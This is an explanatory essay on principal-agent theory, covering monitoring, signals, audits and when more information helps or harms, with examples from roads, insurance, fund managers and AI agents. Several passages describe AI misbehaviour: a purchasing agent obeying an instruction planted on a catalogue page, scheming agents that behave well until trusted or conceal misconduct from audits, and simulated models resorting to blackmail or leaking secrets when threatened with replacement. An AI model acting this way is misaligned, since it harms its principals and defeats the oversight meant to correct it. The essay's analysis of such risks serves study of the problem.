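# Monitoring agents whose behaviour cannot be fully observed: when information gives a principal control

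## Principals, agents and what control requires

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, and cannot see everything the agent does. Shareholders have this problem with managers, voters with officials, households with builders, and companies with the AI systems they now leave to work unsupervised for hours. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which gave the subject much of its vocabulary, begins with Adam Smith's remark of 1776 that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not guard it with the "anxious vigilance" they would give their own. Watching the agent more closely costs money, and a principal can learn a great deal about an agent without gaining any influence over what it does.

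When a village pays a contractor to lay stone to a certain depth on a road, the contractor can lay less and keep the difference, because a thin road looks much like a thick one on opening day. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured this kind of loss in more than 600 Indonesian village road projects by comparing each road's official cost with an independent estimate by engineers. According to the research centre J-PAL's summary of the study, *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, 27.7 percent of the spending was missing where the chance of a government audit was 4 percent, and 19.2 percent was missing where the builders knew an audit was certain.

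Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a factory that leaves its reordering to an AI agent, which can spend up to 50,000 rupees an order without asking. One morning a supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies, and places forty orders at 20 percent above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is within the agent's authority, but if all of them are at the spending limit, the factory overpays by about 333,000 rupees.

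The village and the factory are principals, and the contractor and the AI system are their agents. A hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe directly, such as how much stone the contractor put into the road. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as what the contractor knows about the ground or its own honesty, or the catalogue page that the AI agent read and the factory never saw. A signal is anything the principal observes whose probability may depend on what the agent did or knows, such as an invoice, a core drilled out of the road or a log of orders. Monitoring means collecting signals. Control is the principal's ability to bring the agent's actions, or their results, closer to what the principal wants.

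Some writers don't separate monitoring from control. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay and operating rules as monitoring, alongside measuring and observing. The common law makes control part of the relationship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes the definition, in which an agent acts "subject to the principal's right of control". But that right is of little use to a village that cannot tell how much stone is in its road. Even if the village can tell, it may have no other contractor to hire. Limiting monitoring to measuring and observing lets us ask when it produces control.

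### What the principal can do with information

A principal can use what it learns to stop or correct the act, by holding the order before it goes out or making the contractor lay the missing stone. It can also reward or punish the agent, which leaves this road as it is but affects the next one by changing what contractors expect. Or it can decide whether to keep the agent.

Punishing an agent and choosing a better one are easy to confuse, since both may end in dismissal. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, separated the two aims for elections, in which voters may want to sanction poor performance or to select a good type of politician. These aims can conflict, because a voter who considers only the future will re-elect a lazy incumbent if the challenger seems likely to be worse, and an incumbent who knows this has little to fear from being lazy. The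 aims are compatible if the difference between candidates is how prone they are to slack, because replacing an incumbent who slacked is then also the best choice for the next term.

### When information gives control

Information raises control only if four conditions hold. The first is that the signal must depend on what the agent did. A photograph of the finished road fails this test because the road would look the same over eight centimetres of stone as over fifteen. Suppose the village thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the contractor skimped, and a drilled core comes out thin nine times in ten if the contractor skimped and one time in ten otherwise. A thin core then raises the village's estimate to 79 percent (0.27 out of 0.34). A good-looking photograph is equally likely either way, so it leaves the estimate at 30 percent. The economist Bengt Holmström later turned this idea into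 a theorem.

The signal must also reach the principal undistorted. Residents of the villages Olken studied could report on the road project through comment forms, but J-PAL notes that the forms had an effect only when schools distributed them. Local officials distributed the other forms, and some of them may have had reasons to want problems to go unreported.

The principal must also be able and willing to act. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. A receipt for such a purchase is accurate but comes too late to prevent it. A principal who can still act may be unwilling to. A family that discovers in November, with the roof off, that its builder has been cutting corners will often pay without complaint, because no other builder could come before spring.

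Finally, the agent must expect all this and respond as the principal hoped. Drivers brake for a speed camera they know about and accelerate after passing it. A hidden camera would catch more of them, but it would not slow anyone down until drivers learned about it.

How much the agent's expectations matter depends on what the principal plans to do. An approval step can stop a bad order even if the agent doesn't know the step exists, but punishment deters only an agent that expects it. Dismissal removes a bad agent whether or not the agent expected it. However, an agent that expects to be dismissed for bad behaviour may behave well until the principal trusts it, which makes its early behaviour poor evidence of what it will do later. Olken's audits were only partly successful. Every team in the audited villages knew the auditors would come, yet almost a fifth of the money still went missing.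 Many people considered the auditors' agency corrupt, so the teams may have doubted that the auditors would report the theft or that anyone would act on the report.

### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling speak of an agency relationship whenever a principal hires an agent by contract and leaves some of the decisions to it. They divide the cost of this relationship into monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. The principal pays for monitoring, while the agent may pay for bonding, which guarantees that it will not do certain harmful things or that the principal will be compensated if it does. A contractor's deposit is one example of bonding. Residual loss is what the principal still loses, after all the monitoring and bonding worth paying for, because the agent's decisions differ from those that would have served the principal best.

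As a rough illustration, suppose the road's budget is 100. When audits are rare, the village loses 27.7, nearly all of it residual loss. Now suppose an audit is guaranteed and costs 3, and the contractor spends 1 on keeping records that an auditor can check. Residual loss falls to 19.2 and the total loss to 23.2, so the audit is worth paying for. If the audit cost more than 7.5, the village would lose less by accepting the theft.

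A principal that cannot see effort may also have to overpay for it. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use the example of a gold mine in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. A find is worth $2,000 to the owner and a failure $500, and hard work raises the chance of a find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for a find, persuades the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

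Hard work raises the miner's chance of earning that bonus only from one in three to two in three, so the bonus must be three times the miner's cost of working, putting that cost at about $33. A miner who works hard can expect about $67. The surplus of about $33 is a rent, which is what an agent receives beyond the cost of doing the work because the principal cannot see its conduct. An owner who could watch the miner would pay $33 for hard work and nothing for idling, so a perfect monitor is worth at most $33 to this owner.

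### Agents that draw no wage

The miner has interests of its own that money can serve, but an AI system is not paid. Its developers shape its behaviour in training, and whoever deploys it decides which tools, data and permissions it has.

Darapaneni and colleagues hold that an artificial agent has no interests, which removes the classical source of conflict with its principal but not the resulting losses. Nobody can specify an objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also acts on material its principal never sees, and the principal sees the forty orders but not the steps that led to them. On their account, incentive pay cannot solve these problems, which leaves monitoring and a form of bonding in which designers limit what the agent can do.

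The company that supplies the model does get paid. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that a supplier who charges by the token, the fragment of text in which such services bill, gains by padding the work or quietly running a cheaper model. This is moral hazard with a firm as the agent, but the classical theory usually doesn't cover an agent that chooses which model to run as well as how much effort to spend. The paper extends the theory to both choices. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) goes further and treats AI agents themselves as maximising money, either by design or because training has passed the provider's goals on to them. It grants that this assumption partly conflates agents with the companies behind them. That is a large concession, because a firm may aim to save on computing without its model having the same aim.

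A principal may be able to motivate an agent with something other than money. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes computing time, memory, tools and authority, which a principal can grant or withhold according to an agent's record. In 240 runs with two models on 60 checkable tasks, phrasing the prompt as an incentive had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated resources task by task raised success on the hardest family of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. That gain is weaker evidence about incentives than it appears, because a model with more time to think will do better on hard tasks whether or not the prospect of that time influenced it.

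*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) came closer to testing whether models follow payoffs. In a text game, a model could collect a small reward for itself, or give up the reward and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing a teammate. Paying was in the model's own interest only if its share of the team's prize exceeded 0.35 plus the fee, or 0.45 at a fee of 0.10. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched to paying almost exactly at that threshold, with an average error of 0.013 over nine fees, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to it. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, paid in 97.9 percent of the cases in which paying left it worse off, although its answers showed that it understood the payoffs perfectly. Opus also paid in 46.3 percent of such cases, despite switching close to the threshold.

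A principal who designed rewards for the textbook agent would have predicted Sol's behaviour well and Fable's badly. Fable's departure from the theory helped its teammate, but the next model's might not. Stopping a bad act and withdrawing an agent that performs badly work almost the same way for AI agents as for humans. A principal can rely on rewards and punishments only where a test has shown that the particular model responds to them.

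### The dispute over more capable agents

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how far the theory applies beyond present systems. The dispute began with a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who feared that machine learning would make people much better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they hold, and that some systems would come to seek influence for its own sake, until humans lost control of events. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) read this as a prediction that agency rents and failures would grow so large that people ended up worse off than before. He found no support for this in the literature. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when outcomes are noisy, when agents are difficult to replace or can coordinate, and when the parties are impatient or averse to risk, but not that they get worse as agents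 get smarter. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are typically modest.

Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers and would not obviously do worse with more capable ones. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him in 1483 and took the throne as Richard III. Since advisers have also deposed many adult kings, this case would count against Hanson only if child monarchs lost their thrones more often than adults.

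Carlier and Davidson (2020) give the fullest reply in a forum post, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They consulted several economists and asked Christiano what the scenario implied. Christiano expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents rather than extraordinary ones, grow rich on them, and later compete with humans for influence or come into conflict with them. Principal-agent theory does not cover that later harm, just as a model of shirking does not measure the loss when an employee saves up wages, buys a gun and shoots the employer.

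Carlier and Davidson also considered an older fear, that a very capable system might pursue its assigned goal by some catastrophic means its designers never thought of. Standard models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model without that assumption is easy to write down, but that few people bother because the bad result follows immediately.

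Two of Carlier and Davidson's more general objections bear on monitoring. They object that the literature almost never pairs a weak principal with a more capable agent; they searched, asked contract theorists, and found two papers that did. They also object that most models assume enforceable contracts. Jensen and Meckling noted that courts and police enforce the contracts they studied. A sufficiently powerful AI system might face no comparable restraint. Carlier and Davidson thought this problem less serious, because people would stop using AI agents they could not hold to an agreement. That assumes people would notice in time, which they may not if the agent's conduct is hidden. They were least concerned about the missing wage, since a model could replace it with computing power.

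Hanson objected that any theory's models are limited and sensitive to their assumptions, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful all the same. Hanson also maintained that models with limited principals and fully rational agents do exist and show no huge rents. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson linked three papers, which by that reader's account limit either the agent or both sides equally. Hanson is right that a limited model can still teach something. But the lack of any finding against smarter agents offers little reassurance if hardly anyone has built a model that could have produced one. Carlier and Davidson thought new models could help estimate how large AI rents might be. They expected complex, hard-to-monitor tasks to raise rents, and competition among agents that anyone can copy cheaply to lower them.

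### Systems of several AI agents

Rauba and colleagues propose applying the theory now to systems in which a supervising AI agent splits a task among other agents and combines their answers. Each subordinate has its own instructions and tools and sees material that the others do not. To be fully informed, the supervisor would have to take in every document, tool call and intermediate step, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. A human supervisor might need longer to check the work than to do it. They argue that better technology will not remove the difficulty, because nobody can yet reliably read a model's internal computation, and the model's written reasoning may not match that computation.

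If an agent that cannot be fully observed also has goals that conflict with its principal's, the result is a familiar agency problem. AI safety researchers call the covert pursuit of such goals scheming. It is hidden action when the agent is already working against its principal and concealing it. An agent can also exploit hidden information about its own aims by behaving well until it has won trust and wider access. Rauba and colleagues admit that the analogy is loose in one respect, because it is unclear what counts as a contract with an AI system. They suggest treating the system's public release as the moment of hiring.

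The conflict of goals is the weaker half of their case. Much of their evidence comes from simulations that threatened models with replacement, in which some models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, and Darapaneni and colleagues deny that AI agents have interests. Whether or not agents have interests of their own, delegation can lose some of what the principal intended. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover in a chain of agents loses 3 percent, five handovers lose about 14 percent and ten about 26 percent, even if no agent works against the principal. The disagreement does matter when choosing what to look for. Spot checks of the log will reveal that an agent misread a catalogue page, but an agent with something to hide has reason to make the log look ordinary.

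## Choosing information that can change what the agent does

A principal can usually collect far more information than it can use. The village could photograph its road every morning, and the factory could keep a copy of every page its purchasing agent opened. Economists' most complete account of which information is worth having covers the case where a principal bases the agent's pay on what it observes.

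### When a further signal is worth having

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström asked when a principal that already pays by results would gain from adding another signal to the contract. In the model, the agent chooses how hard to work, and the principal sees only the outcome, which depends partly on luck. Paying by results is expensive because the agent dislikes risk and wants compensation for the chance of bad luck.

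Write x for the outcome, y for the further signal, a for the agent's effort and f for the probability of seeing x and y together at that effort. If the principal itself is indifferent to risk, the best pay, s, satisfies

1 / U′(s) = λ + μ × (f_a / f)

Here U′ is the agent's value for one more unit of money. It shrinks as pay grows, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. The constant λ sets a base that makes the job worth taking, and μ, which Holmström proves is positive, is larger when effort is harder to induce. Evidence affects pay only through the likelihood ratio f_a / f, the proportional change in the probability of this observation if the agent worked slightly harder. Pay rises above the base after observations that effort makes more likely and falls below it after those that effort makes less likely, with larger adjustments for stronger evidence.

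Strictly speaking, the principal does not need to infer the agent's effort. It designed the contract so that one level of effort would suit the agent best, and it knows that the agent will choose that level. The contract ties pay to the evidence because expecting to be paid this way leads the agent to choose that level.

If the likelihood ratio does not vary with the signal y once the principal knows the outcome x, pay should not vary with y either. This happens when f splits into g(x, y) × h(x, a), so that the agent's action a affects only the factor that does not depend on y. Holmström proved that a further signal can make both parties better off if and only if no such split exists, which means the signal must provide information about the agent's action that the outcome does not.

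Accident insurance illustrates the theorem. If careful driving makes accidents rarer but doesn't affect how bad they are, then whether an accident happens is evidence about the driver's care, and the size of the damage adds no further evidence. An insurer that is indifferent to risk should therefore charge the driver a fixed amount after any accident and pay the rest, which is how a deductible works.

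Even a noisy signal, such as casual supervision, has some value if it is free, because the principal can attach small rewards or penalties to it. Bearing such a small risk leaves a risk-averse agent barely worse off, but still gives the agent a reason to work.

Holmström's other example is a repairman whose care determines how long a machine runs before it breaks. Some breakdowns start in a component that the repairman does not control. If the owner can tell which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was outside his control. Holmström's formulas imply that when the two kinds of failure are equally frequent, knowing the cause halves the extra pay the repairman needs for bearing risk.

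The theorem depends on some generous assumptions. Both parties see the signal and can write it into the contract, and the contract can take any form. The principal must also be able to both raise and cut pay, because the proof relies on raising it after some readings of the signal and cutting it after others.

### What a flag is worth

The theorem identifies which signals are valuable but not how valuable they are, so an example helps. Suppose proper work costs an agent 10 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, while skimping costs nothing and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The agent does not mind risk, but the principal cannot pay it less than zero. If the principal pays a bonus based only on success, proper work raises the agent's chance of earning it by 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be 50 to cover the cost of 10. An agent that works properly earns the bonus 80 percent of the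 time, so its expected pay is 40, of which 30 is rent.

Suppose the principal adds a monitor that flags half of all skimping and never flags proper work, and pays the bonus only for success without a flag. An agent achieves this 80 percent of the time by working properly and 30 percent of the time by skimping. With a gap of 50 percentage points, a bonus of 20 is enough, and expected pay falls to 16. Although this monitor misses half of all skimping, it saves 24 of the 30 that a perfect one would save.

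A flag that comes up half the time whatever the agent does saves the principal nothing. If the principal withholds the bonus after such a flag, the agent's chances of earning it fall to 40 percent with proper work and 30 percent with skimping. The principal then has to raise the bonus to 100, and expected pay is still 40.

A signal can be evidence about the agent and still be useless to the principal. Suppose customers complain after half of all failures and never after a success. Complaints then follow 20 percent of skimped jobs and 10 percent of proper ones. But the principal already knows whether the job failed, and a failure due to skimping is no more likely to bring a complaint than a failure due to bad luck, so expected pay stays at 40.

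Holmström's model does not cover this agent, who is indifferent to risk, but Xia's *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) does. The principal should concentrate pay on the observation whose probability under proper work is highest relative to its probability under skimping. If L is the ratio of those two probabilities, expected pay in this example is 10 × L / (L − 1). L is 80/60, or 1.33, for success alone and 80/30, or 2.67, for success without a flag. False alarms add little to expected pay here. If the monitor also flagged a tenth of all proper work, L would fall to 2.4 and expected pay would rise only from 16 to about 17.

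Firms often have much richer data than a flag. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) considers call centres, where software turns recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory", and more detailed ratings cost more to produce. A recording affects the worker's incentive only through its likelihood ratio, so the firm should rank recordings by that ratio and divide the ranking into grades.

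Grading evidence coarsely can add little to what a firm spends on pay. In one of Li and Yang's examples, the worker is risk-averse and the strength of the evidence varies evenly from bad to good. Their formula implies that a firm paying a single bonus for the best third of the evidence spends 12.5 percent more on pay than a firm that adjusts pay to every gradation.

### Ranking one monitor against another

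Holmström believed that the only general way to compare signals was a method that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951. Signal P ranks above signal Q if someone who had only P could imitate Q by adding noise, without knowing what the agent did. Formally,

Q_i(y) = Σ_x P_i(x) K(x, y)

where P_i(x) is the probability that P reads x when the agent has done i, and K(x, y) is the probability of reporting y after reading x. The noise K must be the same for every i. Statisticians call this garbling. Whoever has P can copy any decision rule that works with Q, so P is at least as good for every purpose. Blackwell also proved the converse: if Q is not a garbling of P, there is some decision for which Q is better.

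The method leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Xia compares a steady measure of performance that is right 70 percent of the time with a patchy one that is blank half the time and otherwise right 80 percent of the time. Neither is a garbling of the other. If the worker does not mind risk, the patchy measure is cheaper, with expected pay of 2.7 against 3.5. If the worker is risk-averse, the steady measure can be slightly cheaper (17.5 against 17.8 in Xia's example), because the patchy one requires a large bonus that the worker seldom gets. Replacing the blanks with weak hints that are right 60 percent of the time gives a signal that ranks above the patchy one and lowers the risk-averse worker's expected pay to 15.5.

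Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, applies the ranking to repeated audits of an AI agent. The agent may be working honestly or misbehaving in one of two ways, which could be cheating on the task and concealing what it does. Suppose that cheating sets off more alarms than honest work and concealment sets off fewer. Liu's two audits then have these chances of raising an alarm:

| What the agent is doing | Audit P | Audit Q |
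|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 50% |
| Concealment | 20% | 40% |
| Cheating | 80% | 73% |

Liu showed that audit P never ranks above audit Q, however many times the principal repeats them, even though both kinds of misconduct move P's alarm rate further from the honest rate. This disproved a conjecture by four economists that passing a set of tests, as P does, would be enough to rank one audit above another after sufficiently many repetitions.

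Suppose the principal considers honesty, concealment and cheating equally likely. Leaving the agent running is worth 2 if it is honest, restricting it is worth 1 if it is misbehaving, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. One Q audit gives the principal an expected 0.71, while one P audit gives 0.67, the same as no audit. P's alarm rates for concealment and cheating average exactly 50 percent, the same as for honest work, so an alarm helps to tell cheating from concealment but is not evidence of misconduct in general.

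With two audits the order reverses, and P gives about 0.79 against 0.73 for Q. Two P alarms suggest cheating, one suggests honesty, and none suggests concealment. By Liu's theorem, Q would still be better for some other decision. A principal therefore cannot choose between these audits until it knows how many it will run and what it will do with the results.

Liu finds that if two audits measure the same thing and one makes more random errors, the noisier audit is worse however many times both are repeated. But a monitor that is worse at detecting every fault may not rank below its rival. In Liu's example, one monitor identifies two faults 40 and 80 percent of the time, another identifies them 39 and 10 percent of the time, and both otherwise report at random. The weaker monitor is still not a garbling of the stronger one.

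Liu's advice on deterrence is less convincing. The paper proposes restricting the agent if any audit in a block gives the suspicious result, and it treats the chance of restriction after misconduct as the deterrent. But a penalty deters misconduct only to the extent that misconduct makes the penalty more likely. With three Q audits, the chance of restriction is 98 percent for an agent that cheats, 78 percent for one that conceals and 87.5 percent for one that is honest. An agent that wanted to avoid restriction would therefore do better to conceal than to be honest.

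### A limit from control theory

Pay and penalties work on the agent's choice. A principal may instead want to observe what has happened and correct it, which is the problem that control engineers study. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a physics paper published in 2000, measured the disorder of a system by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. This is the uncertainty, in bits, about which state the system is in. They compared a controller that acts blindly, which engineers call open-loop control, with one that observes the system first, which they call closed-loop control. The reductions in entropy that the two can achieve satisfy

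ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

where I(X; C) is the number of bits that the controller's observation gives it about the system. Each bit of observation therefore removes at most one bit of disorder beyond what blind control could remove.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it without looking leaves it equally likely to be up or down. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information, and can make sure the switch is down by flipping it only when it is up. If the controller reads the position correctly only nine times in ten, it gains 0.53 bits and removes 0.53 bits of disorder by acting on them.

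*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single intervention. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to a chaotic system, whose own motion adds uncertainty at every step. The controller must gather at least as many bits per step as the motion adds just to keep the uncertainty from growing. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, uses the bound to derive the least information a controller needs for a given improvement.

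The blind term can matter more to a principal than the information. A controller that could force every switch down would not need to look at them. Similarly, a cap on the price that the factory's purchasing agent may pay blocks an overpriced order regardless of what the agent has read in a catalogue.

The bound is at best a rough guide to monitoring. Low entropy does not imply good conduct, since an agent that always skimps is perfectly predictable. Touchette and Lloyd treat limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control. Their system also does not react to the prospect of being observed, whereas an agent may. In the bonus example, the agent works properly, so the monitor never raises a flag and the principal gets zero bits of information from it. Yet the monitor cuts expected pay from 40 to 16, because the agent knows what would happen if it skimped. The bound applies to a principal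 that catches and corrects errors, but it does not limit deterrence.

### When better information makes things worse

Under Holmström's assumptions a principal can always ignore a signal, so having it does no harm. Several economists have found harm by relaxing those assumptions. (Andrea Prat's argument is different: experts who know that the principal sees their actions may do what looks competent instead of what they think best.)

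Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, drop the assumption that the contract can take any form. Their principal awards a fixed prize, such as a promotion or a pass, if the agent's observed performance clears a threshold. In their example of an exam, a student who will face a single question has to master everything to be sure of passing, whereas one who will face many questions can pass by mastering 70 percent of the material.

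Suppose passing is worth 100 to a student, and learning a share q of the course takes effort of 45q² on the same scale. If one random question decides the result, each further percentage point of the course adds one percentage point to the chance of passing. That is worth 1 and takes at most 0.9 in effort, so the student learns the whole course. If the exam covers the whole course and the pass mark is 70 percent, the student stops at 70 percent.

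Better information can also help. If passing is worth only 40, the thorough exam raises the share of the course that the student learns from 44 to 70 percent. If passing is worth 20, the thorough exam does harm again. The student would have learned 22 percent of the course in the hope of a lucky question, but now gives up, because learning 70 percent takes effort equivalent to 22, which is more than passing is worth.

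In the first case, the professor could restore the student's effort by raising the pass mark to 100 percent. Cowen and Glazer argue that a principal may still prefer to know less even when it can choose the threshold, partly because a well-informed principal awards the prize whenever the agent does just enough. They also suggest that firms may benefit from replacing managers regularly, since workers have to prove themselves again to each new one. Holmström had already noted the exception in passing, writing that an informative signal may not help a principal who considers only simple contracts, such as those that change pay in steps.

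*Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?* (Zhu, 2019) drops a different assumption, that both sides see the signal and can write it into the contract. In its model, the principal sees the data privately and cannot commit to ignoring weak evidence. (Promising to carry out costly inspections raises a similar problem.) Punishment destroys value, as dismissal does, rather than transferring it to the principal as a fine would.

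Suppose working costs the agent 9, and accidents happen 1 percent of the time if it works and 10 percent if it shirks. A punishment of 100 after each accident is just enough to make the agent work, and a working agent expects to lose 1 through bad luck. The principal then acquires a performance score that is bad 50 percent of the time if the agent works and 60 percent if it shirks. Punishing after either an accident or a bad score increases the difference in the chance of punishment between shirking and working from 9 percentage points to 13.5. Any given punishment now gives the agent a stronger reason to work, so a principal that wants effort will use the score.

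But a working agent now faces punishment about half the time. Even if the contract cuts the punishment to 67, the least that will make the agent work, the agent expects to lose 34. If the work is worth 20 more than it costs, the two parties together gain 19 with the accident record alone but lose 14 when the score is added. They are better off with a contract without punishment, even though it gives the agent no reason to work. In Zhu's full model, adding a continuous noisy measure to a record of rare bad events can reduce effort from a very high level to zero.

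The principal would gain by promising to disregard the score, but nobody could check whether it kept the promise. Zhu's remedy is to collect less data, for example by measuring overall performance occasionally instead of recording each day's work. Collecting the same data and reading it less often does not help, because the weak evidence is still there when the principal looks.

This argument depends on which promises are believable. Earlier models of private monitoring found that better information never hurts, but Zhu thinks their definition of equilibrium lets the principal commit to an implausible degree, and uses a stricter one. The published version, *Better monitoring … Worse outcome?* (Zhu 2024), applies the argument to firms that collect ever more data on their workers and use it at their own discretion. Holmström thought that a firm's concern for its reputation among workers would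 make it honour unwritten promises about such data. A firm with that kind of reputation might avoid the problem, so the argument matters most for firms without a reputation to protect.

In *Does Improved Information Improve Incentives?*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) drop the assumption that the principal has room to cut pay, and assume instead that the manager cannot earn less than zero. The best contract then resembles a stock option, paying the manager nothing if output is below a target and the whole excess if output is above it. Extra effort therefore benefits the manager only if output ends up above the target.

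Suppose a hard-working manager produces 100 on average, luck adds or subtracts up to 20, with every amount equally likely, and the target is 110. The manager has a 25 percent chance of beating the target, so one more unit of output is worth a quarter of a unit to the manager. If the range of luck shrinks to 10 either way, that chance falls to zero and the manager no longer has a reason to work. With a target of 90, the same gain in precision raises the chance from 75 to 100 percent and strengthens the reason to work.

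Chaigneau and colleagues get similar results for risk-averse managers, so the floor on pay causes the effect, not the manager's attitude to risk. Their result is milder than Zhu's because more precise measurement makes the option cheaper, and a principal that can redesign the contract never loses profit overall, even when effort falls. A firm that leaves old options in place while its measurements improve is not guaranteed to avoid a loss of profit.

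A floor on pay can also make an informative signal worthless. Holmström pointed out that a principal can save money by investigating only when results are bad. Suppose the monitor in the bonus example inspects only failed jobs and flags half of those on which the agent skimped. The agent already gets nothing after a failure, so the principal cannot cut its pay after a flag. Rewarding unflagged failures would not help either, because they happen 20 percent of the time whether the agent works properly or skimps. Expected pay therefore stays at 40. If the principal could fine the agent 30 after a flag, it could cut the bonus to 20 and expected pay to 16. If it cannot impose fines, it should inspect successes instead, which also reduces expected pay to 16.

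## Whether to observe results or actions

An investor who hands savings to a fund manager can look at the return, the list of shares the manager bought, or both. The list helps to separate skill from luck and costs almost nothing to put online. Yet in the early 2000s American mutual funds had to disclose their holdings only every six months, and the industry resisted proposals to require more. One argument for secrecy is that rivals could copy a fund's strategy. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, looked for a reason for secrecy that would hold even if no rival saw the list.

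In the models of Cowen and Glazer, Zhu, and Chaigneau and colleagues, better information can do harm by making the agent work less. In Prat's model, which leaves out effort, the agent is an expert with private evidence about which action is right, and it may ignore that evidence to look competent.

### An expert who wants to look able

Prat (2004), in a draft of *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, describes a fund manager who must choose between blue chips (shares of large, established companies) and shares of small technology firms. An able manager has better evidence about which will do well, but neither the manager nor the investor knows whether this manager is able. The investor cannot tie the manager's pay to the return, because US law restricts such bonuses in mutual funds, and can only keep or replace the manager. The manager therefore wants the investor to think that he or she is able.

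The numerical example in the published paper is abstract, but it fits this story. Half of all managers are able, and technology shares beat blue chips in half of all years. In those years, an able manager's evidence always points to technology shares. In the other years, it is equally likely to point to either. A mediocre manager's evidence is equally likely to point to either in every year.

If the investor sees only whether the manager chose well, the manager does best by following the evidence. Half of managers are able. An able manager is right three times in four and a mediocre one half the time, so the investor can expect the right choice 5/8 of the time. Success raises the investor's estimate that the manager is able from 50 to 60 percent, and failure lowers it to 33 percent. (The paper mistakenly gives 40 percent for failure.) Replacing every manager who fails therefore raises the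 share of able managers from 50 to 56 percent.

Now let the investor see the holdings as well. If managers went on following their evidence, the investor would estimate the chance that a manager is able as follows:

| What the manager bought | Technology shares won | Blue chips won |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | 67% | 50% |
| Blue chips | 0% | 50% |

Buying technology shares never looks worse than buying blue chips, and when technology shares win, it looks much better. If a manager's evidence points to blue chips, blue chips will win with probability 2/3. Buying them gives the manager an expected reputation of 33 percent (2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 0), while buying technology shares gives 56 percent (2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 67), so the manager buys technology shares despite the evidence.

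Since every manager reasons this way, they all buy the same shares, and the purchase is no longer evidence of a manager's ability. They are right half the time, and the investor's estimate of each one stays at 50 percent whatever happens. By looking at the holdings, the investor loses a fifth of the right decisions and can no longer tell good managers from bad.

### When hiding the action helps

Trouble arises when ability matters much more for recognising one state of the world than the other. Prat derived the exact condition. Write p for the chance of a technology year. Let G_T be the gap between an able and a mediocre manager in the chance of recognising a technology year, and G_B the same gap for a blue-chip year. Let T be the average manager's chance of getting technology evidence in a technology year, and F the chance of getting it falsely in a blue-chip year. When technology evidence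 is the more flattering kind, managers will follow their evidence in full view of the investor only if

G_B / G_T ≥ [p / (1 − p)] × (F / T)

A mirror-image inequality applies when blue-chip evidence is more flattering. In the example, ability does not help in blue-chip years, so the left side is 0, while the right side is 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.67. The condition fails, so the investor should not see the holdings. If able managers also recognised at least three in four blue-chip years, the condition would hold. Disclosure would then give the investor a better view of managers' ability without changing how they behave.

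An investor who has decided not to look at the manager's list of investments will be tempted to look later, because the list can reveal more than the result does. A failure alone leaves a one-in-three chance that the manager is able, but a manager who followed the evidence and bought blue chips in a year when technology stocks did better is certainly mediocre. The list is most informative in the cases where the prospect of disclosure does the most damage. An outside rule therefore has to keep the list closed, since a manager who suspects that the investor will look has the same reason to conform as one who knows it.

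Prat also found that seeing results more often makes it safer to see actions, because a manager who goes against the evidence is likely to fail, and the investor is then more likely to see the failure. In the example, an investor who always sees how the choice turned out can also see the holdings at random up to 2/7 of the time, about 29 percent, before managers start to conform. If the investor sees how the choice turned out only half the time, that limit drops to 2/13, about 15 percent.

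This suggests that a principal should avoid publicising a decision before its results are known. More than thirty countries had open-government codes when Prat wrote, and all allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden, which has the oldest such law, released working papers only after the government had carried out the decision. In 1974 the US Supreme Court said presidents could keep some advice confidential because people who expect publication may "temper candor with a concern for appearances".

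Evidence from finance is thinner. Prat cites a 1992 comparison by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny in which American pension funds did worse with their shares than mutual funds. Professional investors watch pension funds closely and have managers explain their strategies, whereas mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The difference in performance fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund also have different clients and choose managers differently, which could explain it without any conformity.

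### When seeing results does harm

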